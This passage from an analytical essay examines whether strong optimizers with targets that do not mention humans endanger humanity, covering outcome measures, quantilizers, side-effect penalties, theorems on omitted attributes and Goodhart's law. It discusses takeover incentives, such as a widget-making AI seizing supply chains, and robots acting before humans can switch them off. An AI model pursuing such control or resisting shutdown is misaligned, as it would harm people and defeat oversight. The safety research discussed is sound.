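These puzzles show that the choice of measure can change the answer, but not that it changes the answer much in a given case. Temperature, one of Critch and Krueger's seven conditions, is an easy case to check. Suppose the Earth's surface could end up anywhere from 3 kelvin, about as cold as empty space, to 3,000 kelvin, far above the melting point of steel. Suppose also that humans survive between 273 and 313 kelvin, or 0 to 40 °C. If every degree counts equally, the survivable range is 40 of the 2,997 degrees, or 1.3%.

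We could also count by the logarithm of the temperature, so that the range from 3 to 30 kelvin gets as much weight as the range from 300 to 3,000. Other choices have some basis in physics. Many formulas use one divided by the temperature, and the heat a surface radiates rises with the fourth power of its temperature.

| Quantity spread evenly | Survivable share |
|---|---|
| Temperature | 1.3% |
| Logarithm of temperature | 2.0% |
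| One divided by temperature | 0.14% |
| Fourth power of temperature | 0.005% |

The shares differ by a factor of about 400, but all of them are small. If we raise the temperature to any fixed power and spread the result evenly, the survivable share never exceeds about 2.3%. The probability in van Fraassen's factory changed much more because his question was about half of the whole range of lengths. The survivable temperatures are a thin slice from the interior of the range, and a scale that stretches smoothly from one end to the other leaves that slice thin. To make it thick, the scale would have to stretch specifically around 290 kelvin. So P1 does not depend on one arbitrary choice of coordinates. If we treated all seven conditions like temperature and multiplied the shares, choosing a logarithmic count over an even one would change the result by a factor of about sixteen, but it would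 be below two in a trillion either way.

The limits of the range matter more than the scale. If the surface could only end up between 200 and 400 kelvin, the survivable share would be 20%, counting each degree equally. If it could get as hot as the centre of the Sun, about 15 million kelvin, the share would be roughly three in a million. *The Fine-Tuning of the Universe for Intelligent Life* describes a "cheap-binoculars fallacy", in which people make an outcome look likely by considering only a narrow range around it. Any outcome also looks unlikely if the range is wide enough. For P1, the range should cover the temperatures that some optimizer might really bring about, and finding its limits takes knowledge of optimizers.

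A scale can have a large survivable share for good reasons. An outdoor thermometer is marked from perhaps −30 to 50 °C, and half of that range is survivable, because its makers were interested in the temperatures at which people live.

### The volume that physics supplies

Physics offers one measure that does not depend on anyone's choice of scale, namely volume in *phase space*. Each point in this space gives the position and momentum of every particle in a system. Switching between the standard coordinate systems of mechanics leaves these volumes unchanged, so van Fraassen's cube example does not apply. By Liouville's theorem, volumes are also preserved over time, so if a set of possible states fills a certain volume now, the states they evolve into will fill the same volume tomorrow.

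Measured this way, P1 is true by an enormous margin. For a closed system with a fixed amount of energy, nearly all of the volume is *thermal equilibrium*, in which the temperature is the same everywhere and nothing is left to drive further change. In a bottle holding 10^22 molecules of air, the share of states with all the molecules in the left half is 1 in 2^(10^22), a number with about 3 × 10^21 digits. Living humans are very far from equilibrium, since they are usually warmer than their surroundings and live on food that can burn in an atmosphere full of oxygen. Gravity complicates this by making matter clump together, but it does not make living things common.

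But machines are just as far from equilibrium. A charged phone battery holds about 50,000 joules. If that energy escapes as heat at room temperature, the volume of available states doubles more than 10^25 times, so states with a charged battery are a minuscule share of the whole. The same is true of power stations, running processors and the cold water that cools them. The pi machine's best outcomes contain enormous quantities of such equipment, so its target region is also a negligible part of phase space. If a tiny share by this measure were a reason to expect an outcome not to happen, it would also be a reason to expect the pi machine to fail.

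A defender could count only outcomes that contain at least one working machine, since a strong optimizer would presumably preserve or build one. Humans are still almost entirely absent from that smaller space, but so is a second machine, because nearly all of the volume belongs to states in which everything except one processor has reached equilibrium. The restricted count therefore predicts that the pi machine will keep one processor running and let the rest of the world decay, which is wrong, because more processors calculate more digits. The count makes humans rare only because it makes everything else rare too, including what the machine is trying to build.

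Phase-space volume also fails as a guide to the present. If equal volumes were equally likely, we would expect the universe to be in equilibrium already. Physicists usually explain why it isn't by assuming that it began in an extraordinarily unusual state. They use volume to work out what will probably happen from a known starting point, which is not how P1 uses it.

### The same problem in cosmology

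Cosmologists and philosophers of religion have argued for decades about a claim very similar to P1. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fine-Tuning*, many physicists hold that the universe's ability to support life depends delicately on the laws of nature, the values of certain constants and the conditions shortly after the universe began. Proponents of the fine-tuning argument consider this too improbable to be luck, and they usually infer either a designer or a vast number of other universes.

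McGrew, McGrew and Vestrup (2001), in *Probabilities and the Fine-Tuning Argument*, argue against inferring a low probability from a narrow range. If a constant could have been any positive number, an even spread would give every interval of length one the same probability. These probabilities must add up to one, but infinitely many equal probabilities add up to zero if each is zero and to more than one otherwise, so no even spread exists. Every finite range is also negligible next to an infinite one, so it would be no more remarkable if life required a constant to lie between 1.000 and 1.001 than if life required it to lie between 0.001 and 10 million. Barnes (2020) lists this as a standard objection, called "normalisability". Colyvan, Garfield and Priest (2005), in *Problems with the Argument from Fine Tuning*, similarly argue that even if the universe is fine-tuned, it does not follow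 that it is improbable.

One reply is to accept that life's dependence on the wider range would also call for an explanation. This requires giving up countable additivity, the standard rule of probability theory that the probability of a countable infinity of separate cases is the sum of their individual probabilities. Shackel notes that giving up the rule would also offer a way out of Bertrand's paradox, but he thinks the resulting theory may be too poor to be worth having.

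We can avoid P1's problem with infinity by putting limits on the outcome space, because an optimizer on Earth has a limited amount of matter and energy. But then the share depends on where we set the limits, as it did for temperature.

*The Fine-Tuning Argument*, by Landsman, opens with a joke by the philosopher John Earman about mud worms who marvel that they could not survive if mud conducted heat slightly differently. The joke works against anyone who concludes that mud must have been made for worms, but it has less force against P1. If someone were about to replace the mud with an unknown material, the worms would have good reason to worry about how little variation they can tolerate, though they would also want to know how that person chooses materials.

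### The appeal to every reasonable measure

Defenders of counting arguments often concede that no measure is uniquely correct, but say this doesn't matter. They argue that humans get a small share under every reasonable measure, and would get a large one only under a measure built around humans. The temperature example supports them up to a point. Humans got less than 3% on four quite different scales, and got half only on a thermometer that people had designed for their own use.

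Taken literally, the claim is false. If every possible list of surviving species counts equally, humans survive on half of them, though this count doesn't favour humans over any other species. A measure that gives more weight to outcomes closer to the present world is also defined without reference to humans, but it gives them a large share because they exist now. A defender of the claim can call the first measure unreasonable because it ignores ecology, but that objection is harder to make against the second.

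The defender can make the weaker claim that *almost* every measure gives humans a small share, because somebody would have to put a lot of specific information into a measure to give them a large one, and most measures don't contain it. But this argument counts measures in the way the original counted outcomes, so the defender needs a further measure, over the measures themselves, to define "most".

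Shackel examined this move in the case of the chords. If we don't know which way of choosing a chord is right, we might treat all the ways as equally likely and average their answers, which he calls *meta-indifference*. Averaging them requires a measure on the set of measures. Like the set of chords, that set has no natural measure, and different choices again give contradictory answers, so adding a further level only repeats the problem.

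Suppose a defender has drawn up a hundred measures. Ninety-nine of them give humans 1.3% of outcome space, and one, which stays close to the present world, gives them 90%. If all hundred get equal weight, the average is 2.2%. If the one that stays close to the present world gets half the weight, because every optimizer has to start from there, the average is 46%. To choose between these weightings, we need to know something about how real optimizers get their targets and what they do to the world they start in, not just how many measures give a low figure.

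## Counting from the world as it is now

The main alternative to equal volume is the default distribution, which weights each outcome by its probability if the optimizer does not act. About eight billion people are alive now, and without a powerful new optimizer, people will almost certainly still be alive a year from now. The vast majority of possible arrangements of the Earth's atoms contain no living people, but the default distribution gives them almost no weight because nothing now under way is likely to produce one within a year.

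Under this measure, the survivable share depends on the date. Suppose, for illustration, that humanity's default risk of extinction is one in a million per year. The probability that humans survive is then 99.999% over the next ten years and 37% over the next million years. Equal volume gives the same share for every date, since it only counts arrangements.

The share also depends on what everyone else does. If one company leaves its AI switched off, a competitor may switch on a similar one a month later. The default distribution for the first AI is a forecast, so it has to include that possibility. If the forecast is grim enough, humans have a small share even though they are alive today.

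### One premise, two opposite results

According to P3, if a target does not mention humans, its region is no closer to the survivable set than a randomly chosen region would be. How close a random region would be depends on the measure.

Suppose the optimizer picks at random among the outcomes in its target region, in proportion to their default probabilities. If the target's ranking is statistically independent of human survival, the risk of extinction stays at its default value. For example, suppose there are a million equally likely default outcomes, and humans die out in a thousand of them, or 0.1%. The top 10,000 outcomes by an unrelated ranking would include about ten in which humans die out, which is again 0.1%. The optimizer's strength does not affect the risk, as in the example with a hundred switches, but people here are as safe as they would have been without the optimizer, rather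 than having a one-in-a-billion chance of survival.

So even if a target has nothing to do with humans, the conclusion depends on how outcomes are weighted. Giving equal volumes equal weight implies that humans will almost certainly die, while using the default distribution implies that the optimizer adds no danger.

Whether a target is independent of human survival also depends on the measure. In the default distribution, the number of digits of pi calculated is closely related to human survival, because people build and run the computers. If we selected the top tenth of ordinary futures by digits of pi, we would mostly get prosperous ones with a large electronics industry. That relation disappears if we consider arrangements of atoms regardless of how they could come about. So anyone who calls a target "unrelated to humans" has to say which outcomes the claim covers.

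Under the default distribution, an optimizer is dangerous only if high scores go with the absence of humans, and the size of the danger depends on how strong that link is. In the example with a million outcomes, suppose that half of the thousand outcomes without humans rank among the top 10,000. An optimizer that picks from those 10,000 then causes extinction with a probability of 500 in 10,000, or 5%, which is fifty times the default risk. If all thousand rank that high, the risk is 10%, and only stronger selection could raise it further. Unlike the counting version, the competition version of the argument gives a reason to expect this link.

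### Quantilizers and their bound

Real optimizers need not pick at random among the best default outcomes, but Jessica Taylor designed an agent that does nearly this with actions instead of outcomes. *New paper* (2015), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, calls the agent a *quantilizer*. The agent starts from a base distribution over actions, which might weight each action by how likely a human is to take it. It then ranks the actions by expected utility and picks one at random from the top share q. With q = 1 it imitates the base distribution, and as q shrinks it comes closer to choosing the best action in that distribution.

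Taylor's motivating example is an agent meant to make money on the stock market. Nothing in that goal would stop a maximizer from causing a crash. A quantilizer that picks from the top tenth of what human traders do would cause a crash only if human traders sometimes do, and at most ten times as often.

The quantilizer keeps only the top tenth of actions, which have a total probability of 0.1 under the base distribution. It multiplies their probabilities by ten so that they add up to one, which is where the factor of ten comes from. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) gives the general rule that a quantilizer chooses no action more than 1/q times as often as the base distribution does. Any expected cost therefore rises by a factor of at most 1/q, provided no action has a negative cost.

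*Embedded Agency* (2019) illustrates the idea with a heap of apples, one of them rotten. If there are a thousand apples and we pick one at random, the chance of getting the rotten one is one in a thousand. If we pick at random from the hundred shiniest, the chance is at most one in a hundred. If we always take the shiniest apple and that is the rotten one, we are certain to get it.

To apply the bound to extinction, let an action's cost be the probability that it leads to human extinction, and suppose this probability averages one in a billion under the base distribution. A quantilizer that picks from the top 2^-k of actions applies k bits of selection.

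| Bits of selection | Extinction risk if scores are unrelated to it | Highest risk the bound allows |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in a billion | 1 in a billion |
| 10 | 1 in a billion | about 1 in a million |
| 20 | 1 in a billion | about 1 in a thousand |
| 30 | 1 in a billion | no limit |

If the default risk of extinction is one in a billion, twenty bits of optimization multiply it by at most 1,048,576, which gives about one in a thousand. Thirty bits could multiply it by more than a billion, so the bound no longer rules out certain extinction. The bound reaches that point at just under 30 bits because a one-in-a-billion event is about 30 bits unlikely. If the default risk were one in a thousand, ten bits would be enough to reach it.

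The figures in the last column are upper bounds. The risk reaches them only if the actions most likely to cause extinction also score highest. If those actions score badly, selection makes people safer.

Taylor also proved that no other strategy offers a better guarantee of this kind. The forum post *When to use quantilization* explains why. If a strategy makes some action far more common than it was in the base distribution, the hidden harm might lie entirely in that action. An apparently cautious agent that maximizes a weighted sum of its score and its similarity to human behaviour has the same problem, because it tends to settle on one action.

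The bound covers a single choice, and MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. Bits add up over repeated choices. Suppose an agent picks from the top half of its actions every day for thirty days. Each day it at most doubles the probability of an action, but over the month it can make a particular sequence of actions 2^30 times as likely, which removes the guarantee in the table. An agent that chose one plan for the whole month from the top half of such plans would only double the risk.

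Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated games in which the score differed from what the designer wanted. In one, a one-legged robot was supposed to hop forward, but its score measured how far it leaned forward. A program that maximized the score leaned over and fell. The quantilizers outperformed the maximizers on the designer's true measure in all three games. But only the quantilizer that picked from the top 1% in the hopping game did much better than plain imitation of human players. In the other two games, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation, and one of these was a pinball game, the only game in which the mathematical guarantee applied.

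### Outcomes that the default distribution leaves out

The most serious objection is that a very capable system can bring about outcomes that have almost no weight in the default distribution. If nobody builds the pi machine, the chance that processors will cover the Earth's surface by the end of the century is practically zero, say one in 2^1,000. An optimizer that achieves this outcome has exerted a thousand bits of optimization relative to the default, far beyond the thirty bits at which the bound stops constraining outcomes.

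Carey restates this problem as a theorem. If a strategy ever takes an action that the base distribution never takes, there is no limit to how badly it might do. A quantilizer avoids the problem because it never takes such actions, but an ordinary maximizer might. The more clearly an AI is a strong optimizer in P2's sense, the less useful the bound is.

The objection works against anyone who cites the bound as a reason to think strong optimizers are safe, but it doesn't show that they are dangerous. Consider a chess program, with random legal moves as the base distribution. Suppose a win takes forty good moves and a random move is good one time in three. The program then needs about 63 bits of selection to win, twice what it takes to exhaust the guarantee in the table. It kills nobody, because all of that selection is for winning at chess, which has no bearing on whether people live. A large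 number of bits allows a large rise in the risk of extinction, but whether the risk rises depends on what the high-scoring actions do to people.

The objection also weakens the reassuring independence result. If we checked thousands of ordinary futures and found that a target's score had no relation to human survival, we would still learn little about a future in which the score is a trillion times higher than in any of them. In the case of pi, we would even draw the wrong conclusion from ordinary futures, because the number of digits computed rises with the number of people as long as people run the computers.

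The failure of a forecast based on ordinary futures doesn't make all arrangements of atoms equally likely. A defender of the counting version may suggest falling back on equal volume when the default distribution gives no guidance, but an optimizer that starts from the present world can bring about something unprecedented in one place and leave the rest alone, as the chess program does.

The base distribution is a problem even for someone who wants to build a quantilizer. *Embedded Agency* raises the question of where a trusted distribution would come from. If it comes from human behaviour, the quantilizer will rarely do anything that people would rarely do, including the inventions that would make a superhuman AI worth having. *When to use quantilization* adds that the actions of a fully general AI could have enormous benefits as well as harms, in which case the net harm can be negative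 and the guarantee fails. A base distribution might look safe on average only because rare, very good actions make up for frequent bad ones, and the quantilizer might select the bad ones. This complication doesn't affect the table, because the probability of extinction can't be negative, but it does affect a designer who cares about more than extinction.

### A present that already suits people

The default distribution is favourable to humans because the present state of the world is. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, argue that people have been acting on their surroundings for a long time, so the current state reflects what they want. A machine that acts without regard to their wishes is more likely to spoil that state than one that does nothing.

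People have built houses where they can live and stored food where they can reach it, and natural selection has fitted human bodies to the Earth's air and temperature. A large change that nobody chose for human benefit will therefore tend to make things worse for humans. Sewers and the eradication of smallpox were large changes that benefited people, but people chose them for that purpose.

This argument connects the two measures. Equal volume may be a reasonable guide to the features of the world that an optimizer resets for its own purposes, while the default distribution is a better guide to the features it leaves alone. Suppose again that each of the seven conditions for human life from the previous section has a 2% chance of suiting humans if the optimizer resets it, and suppose also that resetting one leaves the others unchanged.

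| Conditions reset | Chance that humans survive |
|---|---|
| None | about the default |
| One | 2% |
| Two | 0.04% |
| Seven | about 1 in a trillion |

With these numbers, almost all of the danger comes from the step from none to one, and counting arrangements cannot show whether an optimizer will take that step.

Most of the preferences that people have built into their surroundings concern comfort, property or beauty, and a machine could violate thousands of them without killing anyone.

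Shah and colleagues turned the idea into an algorithm that infers what people want from the present state of the world. In their example, Alice asks a household robot to go to a purple door and forgets to mention a vase in the way. The vase is intact although Alice has been moving around the room. If she hadn't cared about it, she would probably have broken it by now, so the robot infers that she wants it intact and goes around it. The algorithm simulates what Alice might have done in the past and finds the preferences that make the present state most probable. It needs to know in advance how the environment works and which features might matter.

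The algorithm failed in a room where the vase stood far from any route Alice would have taken. She would have left the vase intact whether or not she cared about it, so the intact vase was no evidence of her wishes, and the robot broke it. This happened when the robot knew where Alice had started. If it considered all starting points equally likely, it also took into account pasts in which she could have broken the vase.

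The oxygen in the air is like the distant vase. Until now hardly anyone has been able to remove it, so its presence is almost no evidence of whether people want it there. An AI that learned human preferences only from what people had left intact could easily miss the most important ones, such as the desire for breathable air, and might first learn minor ones, such as the desire for unbroken dishes.

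### Penalties for side effects

Another way to use the present as a guide is to penalize an agent for changing things. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, consider agents that receive, at each step,

task reward − β × deviation from a baseline

where β sets how much side effects matter. With a suitable β, the agent takes a slightly longer route to avoid a vase, but it still breaks eggs when its task is to make an omelette.

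Choosing the baseline is difficult. If the agent compares the world with its starting state, it has a reason to prevent every irreversible change, including those other people make. In one test environment, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry person. The agent could reach its goal just as quickly without touching the dish, but the penalty leads it to knock the sushi off the belt so that nobody can eat it.

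Comparing the world with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing solves the sushi problem. This uses the default distribution as the standard, but the default can be bad. In another environment, a vase will fall off the end of a belt and break unless the agent rescues it. After the agent rescues the vase and collects its reward, the intact vase counts as a deviation from the default, so the agent puts it back on the belt. By the same logic, an AI doctor that had cured a dying patient would have a reason to make sure the patient still died.

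Krakovna and colleagues avoid both problems by comparing each action with doing nothing at that one step. The agent is then penalized only once for rescuing the vase, and it gains nothing by breaking the vase later. To catch delayed effects, the method also simulates what would follow if the agent did nothing from then on. However, the baseline for each action now includes any changes the agent has already made.

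They measure the deviation by *relative reachability*, the average amount by which the agent's action makes states of the world harder to reach. Breaking a hundred vases puts more states out of reach than breaking one, so the penalty is larger. They tested their penalties in small grid worlds and do not claim a complete solution. When Shah and colleagues compared relative reachability with their own algorithm, the relative reachability penalty kept the agent from breaking the distant vase, which it broke under their algorithm. But the penalty also discouraged changes that Alice would have welcomed, such as putting a fresh battery in a toy train before the train stopped.

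Relative reachability gives every state equal weight in the average, so the rarer the states with living humans are, the less it penalizes human extinction. Suppose that P1 is true and that humans are alive in only one in a million states. If the agent kills everyone, it puts those states out of reach, but their loss adds at most one millionth to a penalty that can go as high as one. A designer could raise β to make up for this, but that would also increase the penalty for every other irreversible change, and the agent might then do nothing useful. Equal weighting hardly matters in a grid world with a few vases, but for the whole Earth, the penalty would need a measure that gave states with living people much more weight.

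Limits on optimization also have a practical drawback. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) considers making agents optimize less strongly, on the theory that harmful ways to earn reward take more optimization to find than the behaviour the designers want. It concludes that this would restrict an agent's planning across the board, and that the benefit is unlikely to justify the restriction. It rates *myopic* training, which ignores all consequences beyond a short period, more highly, citing experiments by Farquhar and colleagues in which this kept language-model agents from learning to cheat over several steps. If training rewarded the pi machine only for the digits it calculated today, it would gain nothing from starting on a power station that took ten years to build, but it could still gain from diverting a hospital's electricity this afternoon.

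## Why an optimum strips away what its target leaves out

The competition version of the argument needs a reason why high-scoring outcomes would lack people. In *Of myths and moonshine*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2014) wrote that a system optimizing over n variables, when its objective depends on only k of them, "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If one of those variables matters to people, they may find the result highly undesirable.

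Suppose a program divides a hundred hectares among wheat, pasture and woodland to grow as much wheat as possible. The best plan gives all hundred hectares to wheat. Yudkowsky and Soares quote Russell's remark in *If current AIs are mostly weird in extreme cases, what's the problem?*, another page of their book's online supplement, and support it with the fundamental theorem of linear programming. By that theorem, a problem with a linear objective and linear constraints has, under mild conditions, a best solution at a corner of the permitted region. At a corner, variables sit at their limits, as pasture and woodland do at zero in this example.

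Russell's "often" is important because some variables missing from the objective have no effect on it. The program's objective leaves out the height of the farmhouse door as well as pasture, but a taller or shorter door yields no more wheat, so nothing pushes its height to an extreme. Pasture disappears because it takes up land that wheat could use.

### A model with a shared budget

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model this idea mathematically in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. A state of the world consists of L numbers, one for each attribute that people value. People's utility U is continuous and rises strictly with every attribute. A state s is possible only if it satisfies the constraint C(s) ≤ 0. C also rises strictly with every attribute, so more of one leaves less room for the others. Each attribute i can't fall below a floor b_i.

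A designer gives a robot a target that depends on only J of the L attributes, where J is smaller than L. The target is also continuous and strictly increasing in each of those J attributes. The robot then changes the world step by step through possible states. Its score approaches the highest value of any possible state, or grows without limit if there is no highest value. The designer doesn't know which route the robot will take.

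**Theorem 1.** If the process converges to a final state, every unmentioned attribute is at its floor in that state.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the robot's final state left an unmentioned attribute above its floor. Lowering that attribute slightly would free some of the shared budget, because C rises strictly with every attribute. The robot could use the freed budget to slightly raise one of the J attributes in its target. The new state would be possible and would score higher, so the supposed final state was not the best one.

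The proof doesn't compare the robot's gain with people's loss, so the robot will make a trade that adds only a billionth of a point to its score. But the theorem doesn't imply that the final state is bad. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call the result unsurprising and note that the final state might be the best one for people, who might gladly give up the woodland for more wheat.

**Theorem 2.** The set of possible states with utility of at least u is compact for every u if and only if optimization is costly in the following sense. For every utility level u, every target of the kind described and every unmentioned attribute, there is a number B such that, if the attribute's floor lies below B, the robot eventually brings utility down to u or lower. (If its score keeps swinging instead of settling, utility drops to that level again and again.)

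A set of states is compact if it includes its own boundary and doesn't stretch to infinity in any direction. The condition therefore means that any large enough change to the world, in any direction, leads to a state that is either impossible or bad. It fails if two attributes are perfect substitutes. Suppose the budget is s1 + s2 ≤ 10 and utility is s1 + s2. The states (1,000, −990) and (1,000,000, −999,990) are both possible and both have utility 10, so the robot could keep lowering the second attribute forever without reducing utility, as long as it raised the first by the same amount.

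The proof uses compactness to find the state that scores highest on the robot's target among all possible states with utility of at least u. From there, the robot can again lower an attribute its target leaves out and raise one it includes. The resulting state scores higher than any state with utility of at least u, so its utility must be below u. A robot that keeps raising its score eventually passes the highest score possible with utility of at least u.

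Diminishing returns are the usual reason the condition holds. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's *sensitivity* as the utility people gain from it per unit of budget. If every attribute's sensitivity falls toward zero as the attribute grows, the condition holds under some further technical assumptions. The condition is also plausible when survival is at stake, since no number of processors makes up for missing oxygen. Theorem 2 lets the floor be as low as necessary, while the amount of oxygen in the air can't fall below zero, but zero is low enough because people can't survive without oxygen.

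### The model in numbers

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a system that recommends online content. Its designers care about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of these four attributes, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100, a limit that represents limited attention and screen space. Let each attribute have a minimum of 0.

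If every attribute starts at 5, the squares add up to 4 × 25 = 100 and total value is 20. If the system then maximizes only revenue and quality, it raises both to √50, about 7.07, which uses the whole budget. Diversity and well-being fall to 0, and total value falls to 14.1.

Five each is the best allocation, so any change from there lowers value. In the original example, the system starts with high diversity and well-being, and value rises before it falls. The same happens here if revenue and quality start at 1 and the other two at 7.

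| Revenue and quality, each | Diversity and well-being, each | System's score | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 3 | 6.4 | 6 | 18.8 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 6 | 3.7 | 12 | 19.5 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

For about two thirds of the rise in the system's score, people benefit too. Someone who evaluated the system only during that stretch would conclude that a higher score is good for everybody.

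Utility falls only from 20 to 14.1 because it is a sum here, and plenty of revenue makes up for a ruined community. Extinction depends more on what happens to the omitted attribute than on the total, because survival does not work like a sum. If people needed all four attributes to live, a single zero would kill them. A target that covers three of the four attributes leaves a total of 17.3 instead of 14.1, but the fourth attribute still ends at zero.

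### Is human survival an exception?

Each theorem rests on assumptions that fail in some familiar cases. Whether people survive a strong optimizer depends partly on which of those cases their situation resembles.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that more of an attribute the target mentions always raises the score, but some targets can be fully satisfied. *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, a reply to Russell's remark, considers an AI that can make 15 widgets through efficient production or 10^60 by taking over the world. An AI that maximizes widgets has an enormous incentive to take over, while one whose target is exactly 15 seems to have none.

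The reply argues that this impression is wrong in an uncertain world. If the AI loses (v − 15)² points for making v widgets, then

expected score = −(variance of v) − (average of v − 15)²

Efficient production brings the second term to zero, but the first stays above zero as long as machines break down and suppliers deliver late. The AI can reduce it by building spare capacity, taking control of its supply chain and removing anyone who might interfere. So even a modest target can reward extreme control.

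The AI has a real but limited incentive to take control. If the variance under efficient production is 1, perfect control gains it at most one point. If an attempted takeover has a 1% chance of ending with the AI destroyed and no widgets made, that risk lowers its expected score by 225/100 = 2.25 points, so it does better by leaving people alone. A takeover improves its expected score only if the chance of failure is below one in 225. The widget maximizer should accept far worse odds, because it values even a one-in-a-million chance of 10^60 widgets more than a certain 15. People living with a satiable machine are therefore in the situation the theorem describes only if the machine can overpower them at almost no risk to its task.

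Some people hope that human values *saturate*, meaning that beyond some point more resources no longer add much. In an essay on human and machine values, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asks whether designers could make an AI's values saturate too, if saturation makes optimization by humans safer.

In the proof of Theorem 1, lowering an unmentioned attribute frees something the robot can use, so the proof does not cover an attribute that uses no shared resource. For example, painting a factory green instead of blue takes the same amount of paint, so changing the colour would not help a machine that maximizes output. People, however, occupy land, breathe oxygen and eat crops that need sunlight. The proof works for any amount above zero, however small it may be beside what a planet-sized machine uses.

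The model also leaves out attributes that help the target. Its attributes affect one another only through the shared budget, where each takes from the rest. Suppose a program manages an orchard to grow as many apples as possible. Bees don't appear in its target, but fewer bees would pollinate fewer trees, so the best plan keeps as many bees as the trees need. People are protected in the same way as long as a machine depends on them to run its power stations. They lose that protection once machines can do the work with fewer resources.

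If diversity and well-being can't fall below 4 in the recommendation example, the system leaves them at 4 and raises revenue and quality to 5.8. Total value is then 19.7, almost the maximum. Theorem 1 still holds, but the minimum is high enough that the result is harmless.

Oxygen and the number of people can both physically fall to zero, far below what human survival requires. Something has to enforce a higher minimum, such as a law or a locked valve, and a machine that nobody can stop could presumably remove either. The alternative is to put the minimum into the machine's own instructions. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if a robot keeps every unmentioned attribute at its starting value, a designer can choose a target whose improvement also benefits people. In the example that starts with diversity and well-being at 7, though, such a system could do nothing, because those two attributes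 already use 98 of the 100 units. They also concede that it is hard to keep a robot from affecting a large and unknown set of attributes.

If the recommendation system stopped at 90% of its maximum score and left the rest of the budget to the other attributes, diversity and well-being would be at 3.1 each. At 99%, they would be at 1 each. They keep this much because, under the sum-of-squares budget, the last bit of score uses a lot of resources. If the four attributes instead shared 20 units, with each unit given to one taken from another, stopping at 99% would leave diversity and well-being at 0.1 each. An "almost optimal" outcome can therefore leave people with very different amounts, depending on how much their resources would raise the score.

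Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also consider letting the human switch the robot off or give it a new target at regular intervals. In the worst case this doesn't help, because the robot might destroy a huge amount of an attribute its target leaves out, for a tiny gain, before anyone could react. The only safe choice then is to switch it off immediately.

The prospects improve if the robot is *efficient*, meaning that it takes from unmentioned attributes only what it can use for its target. The human should then target the attributes with the highest sensitivity. For small enough changes, any gain in the robot's score is also a gain for people. At the start of the example, revenue and quality have seven times the sensitivity of the other two attributes, so the robot should pursue them. Once all four attributes reach 5, their sensitivities are equal and the total is 20, the best possible, so the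 human should switch the robot off.

This procedure requires a robot that changes the world slowly enough for people to respond and doesn't interfere when they change its target. Critch and Krueger's prepotent AI doesn't meet that requirement, because by definition nobody can stop it. Such an AI would have to be designed to stop on its own, as a quantilizer is.

### Targets that work until they reach the extremes

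A target can also fail when nobody left anything out on purpose. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once somebody uses it for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this can happen. In *extremal Goodhart*, the one closest to the competition version, outcomes where a measure is extreme may be very different from the ordinary outcomes where people learned how the measure relates to their goal.

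Manheim and Garrabrant contrast extremal Goodhart with *regressional Goodhart*, in which the measure equals the goal plus random noise. Someone who picks the option with the highest measurement is partly picking lucky noise, so the option will achieve less of the goal than its measurement suggests, but still more than average. In extremal Goodhart, the measure stops tracking the goal, and the result may be worse than if nobody had optimized anything.

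One cause is a model that is too simple. Suppose the true value of x units of some good is x − x²/1000, but people have only seen amounts between 0 and 10. Over that range the second term never exceeds 1% of the first, so "more x is better" fits the data almost perfectly. But the true value peaks at 500 units, returns to zero at 1,000, and falls to −2,000 at 2,000. An optimizer told to increase x will go past all of these points if it can.

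The other cause is a change of regime, in which a relation that really holds in the observed range is replaced by a different one outside it. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is the relation between wind speed and height, which changes above the lowest layer of the atmosphere. *Embedded Agency* compares the problem to the difference between interpolating within data and extrapolating beyond it, and says the change often comes with little or no warning.

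Carlsmith considers extremal Goodhart the closest thing he has seen to a formal argument that human value is fragile. As he reconstructs it, a slightly wrong target correlates with the right one in a small space of familiar outcomes, but not in a much larger one. The outcome that maximizes the wrong target should then be about as good, on average, as a random point in the larger space. He adds that the argument isn't airtight and would need to say much more about when and why the correlation breaks down.

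Treating the best outcome as a random point also brings back the problem of choosing a measure, since an outcome drawn from the default distribution would probably include living people. The competition version of the argument avoids this problem because it doesn't assume the best outcome is random.

Extremal Goodhart is a warning about what can happen. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that none of the four Goodhart mechanisms implies that every imperfect measure becomes harmful or that stronger optimization always makes things worse. The effect depends on the measure and on the choices available to the optimizer.

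### When the goal keeps rising anyway

Several recent theorems describe when optimizing a measure hurts the goal behind it. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, proved that this depends on the tail of the error, which is the gap between the measure and the goal. A distribution has a heavy tail if extremely large values are rare but not vanishingly so. Earthquake losses have a heavy tail, for example, while human heights have a light one. If the error has a heavy tail, an extremely high measurement is more likely to reflect a huge error than a huge success.

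El-Mhamdi and Hoang assumed that the error is independent of the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi dropped that assumption in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025). They found that if the goal and the error both follow bell curves and the goal varies more than the error, the goal keeps rising as the measure does. If the goal has twice the error's variance and the two are uncorrelated, the goal rises by about two thirds of a point for each additional point on the measure. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this case benign, although the correlation between measure and goal falls to zero among the highest scores.

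In one constructed case, the error has a heavy tail and large errors tend to come with low values of the goal. Pushing the measure up then drives the goal down to its minimum. Surprisingly, the goal falls faster when the error's tail is lighter, so how the error depends on the goal can matter as much as how heavy its tail is.

Competition for resources would produce the same kind of dependence, since the score is highest when the machine has taken the most from people. But these results depend on the probability distribution over outcomes, which determines which outcomes are in the tail. A different distribution could turn a harmful case into a benign one.

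### How wrong a target has to be

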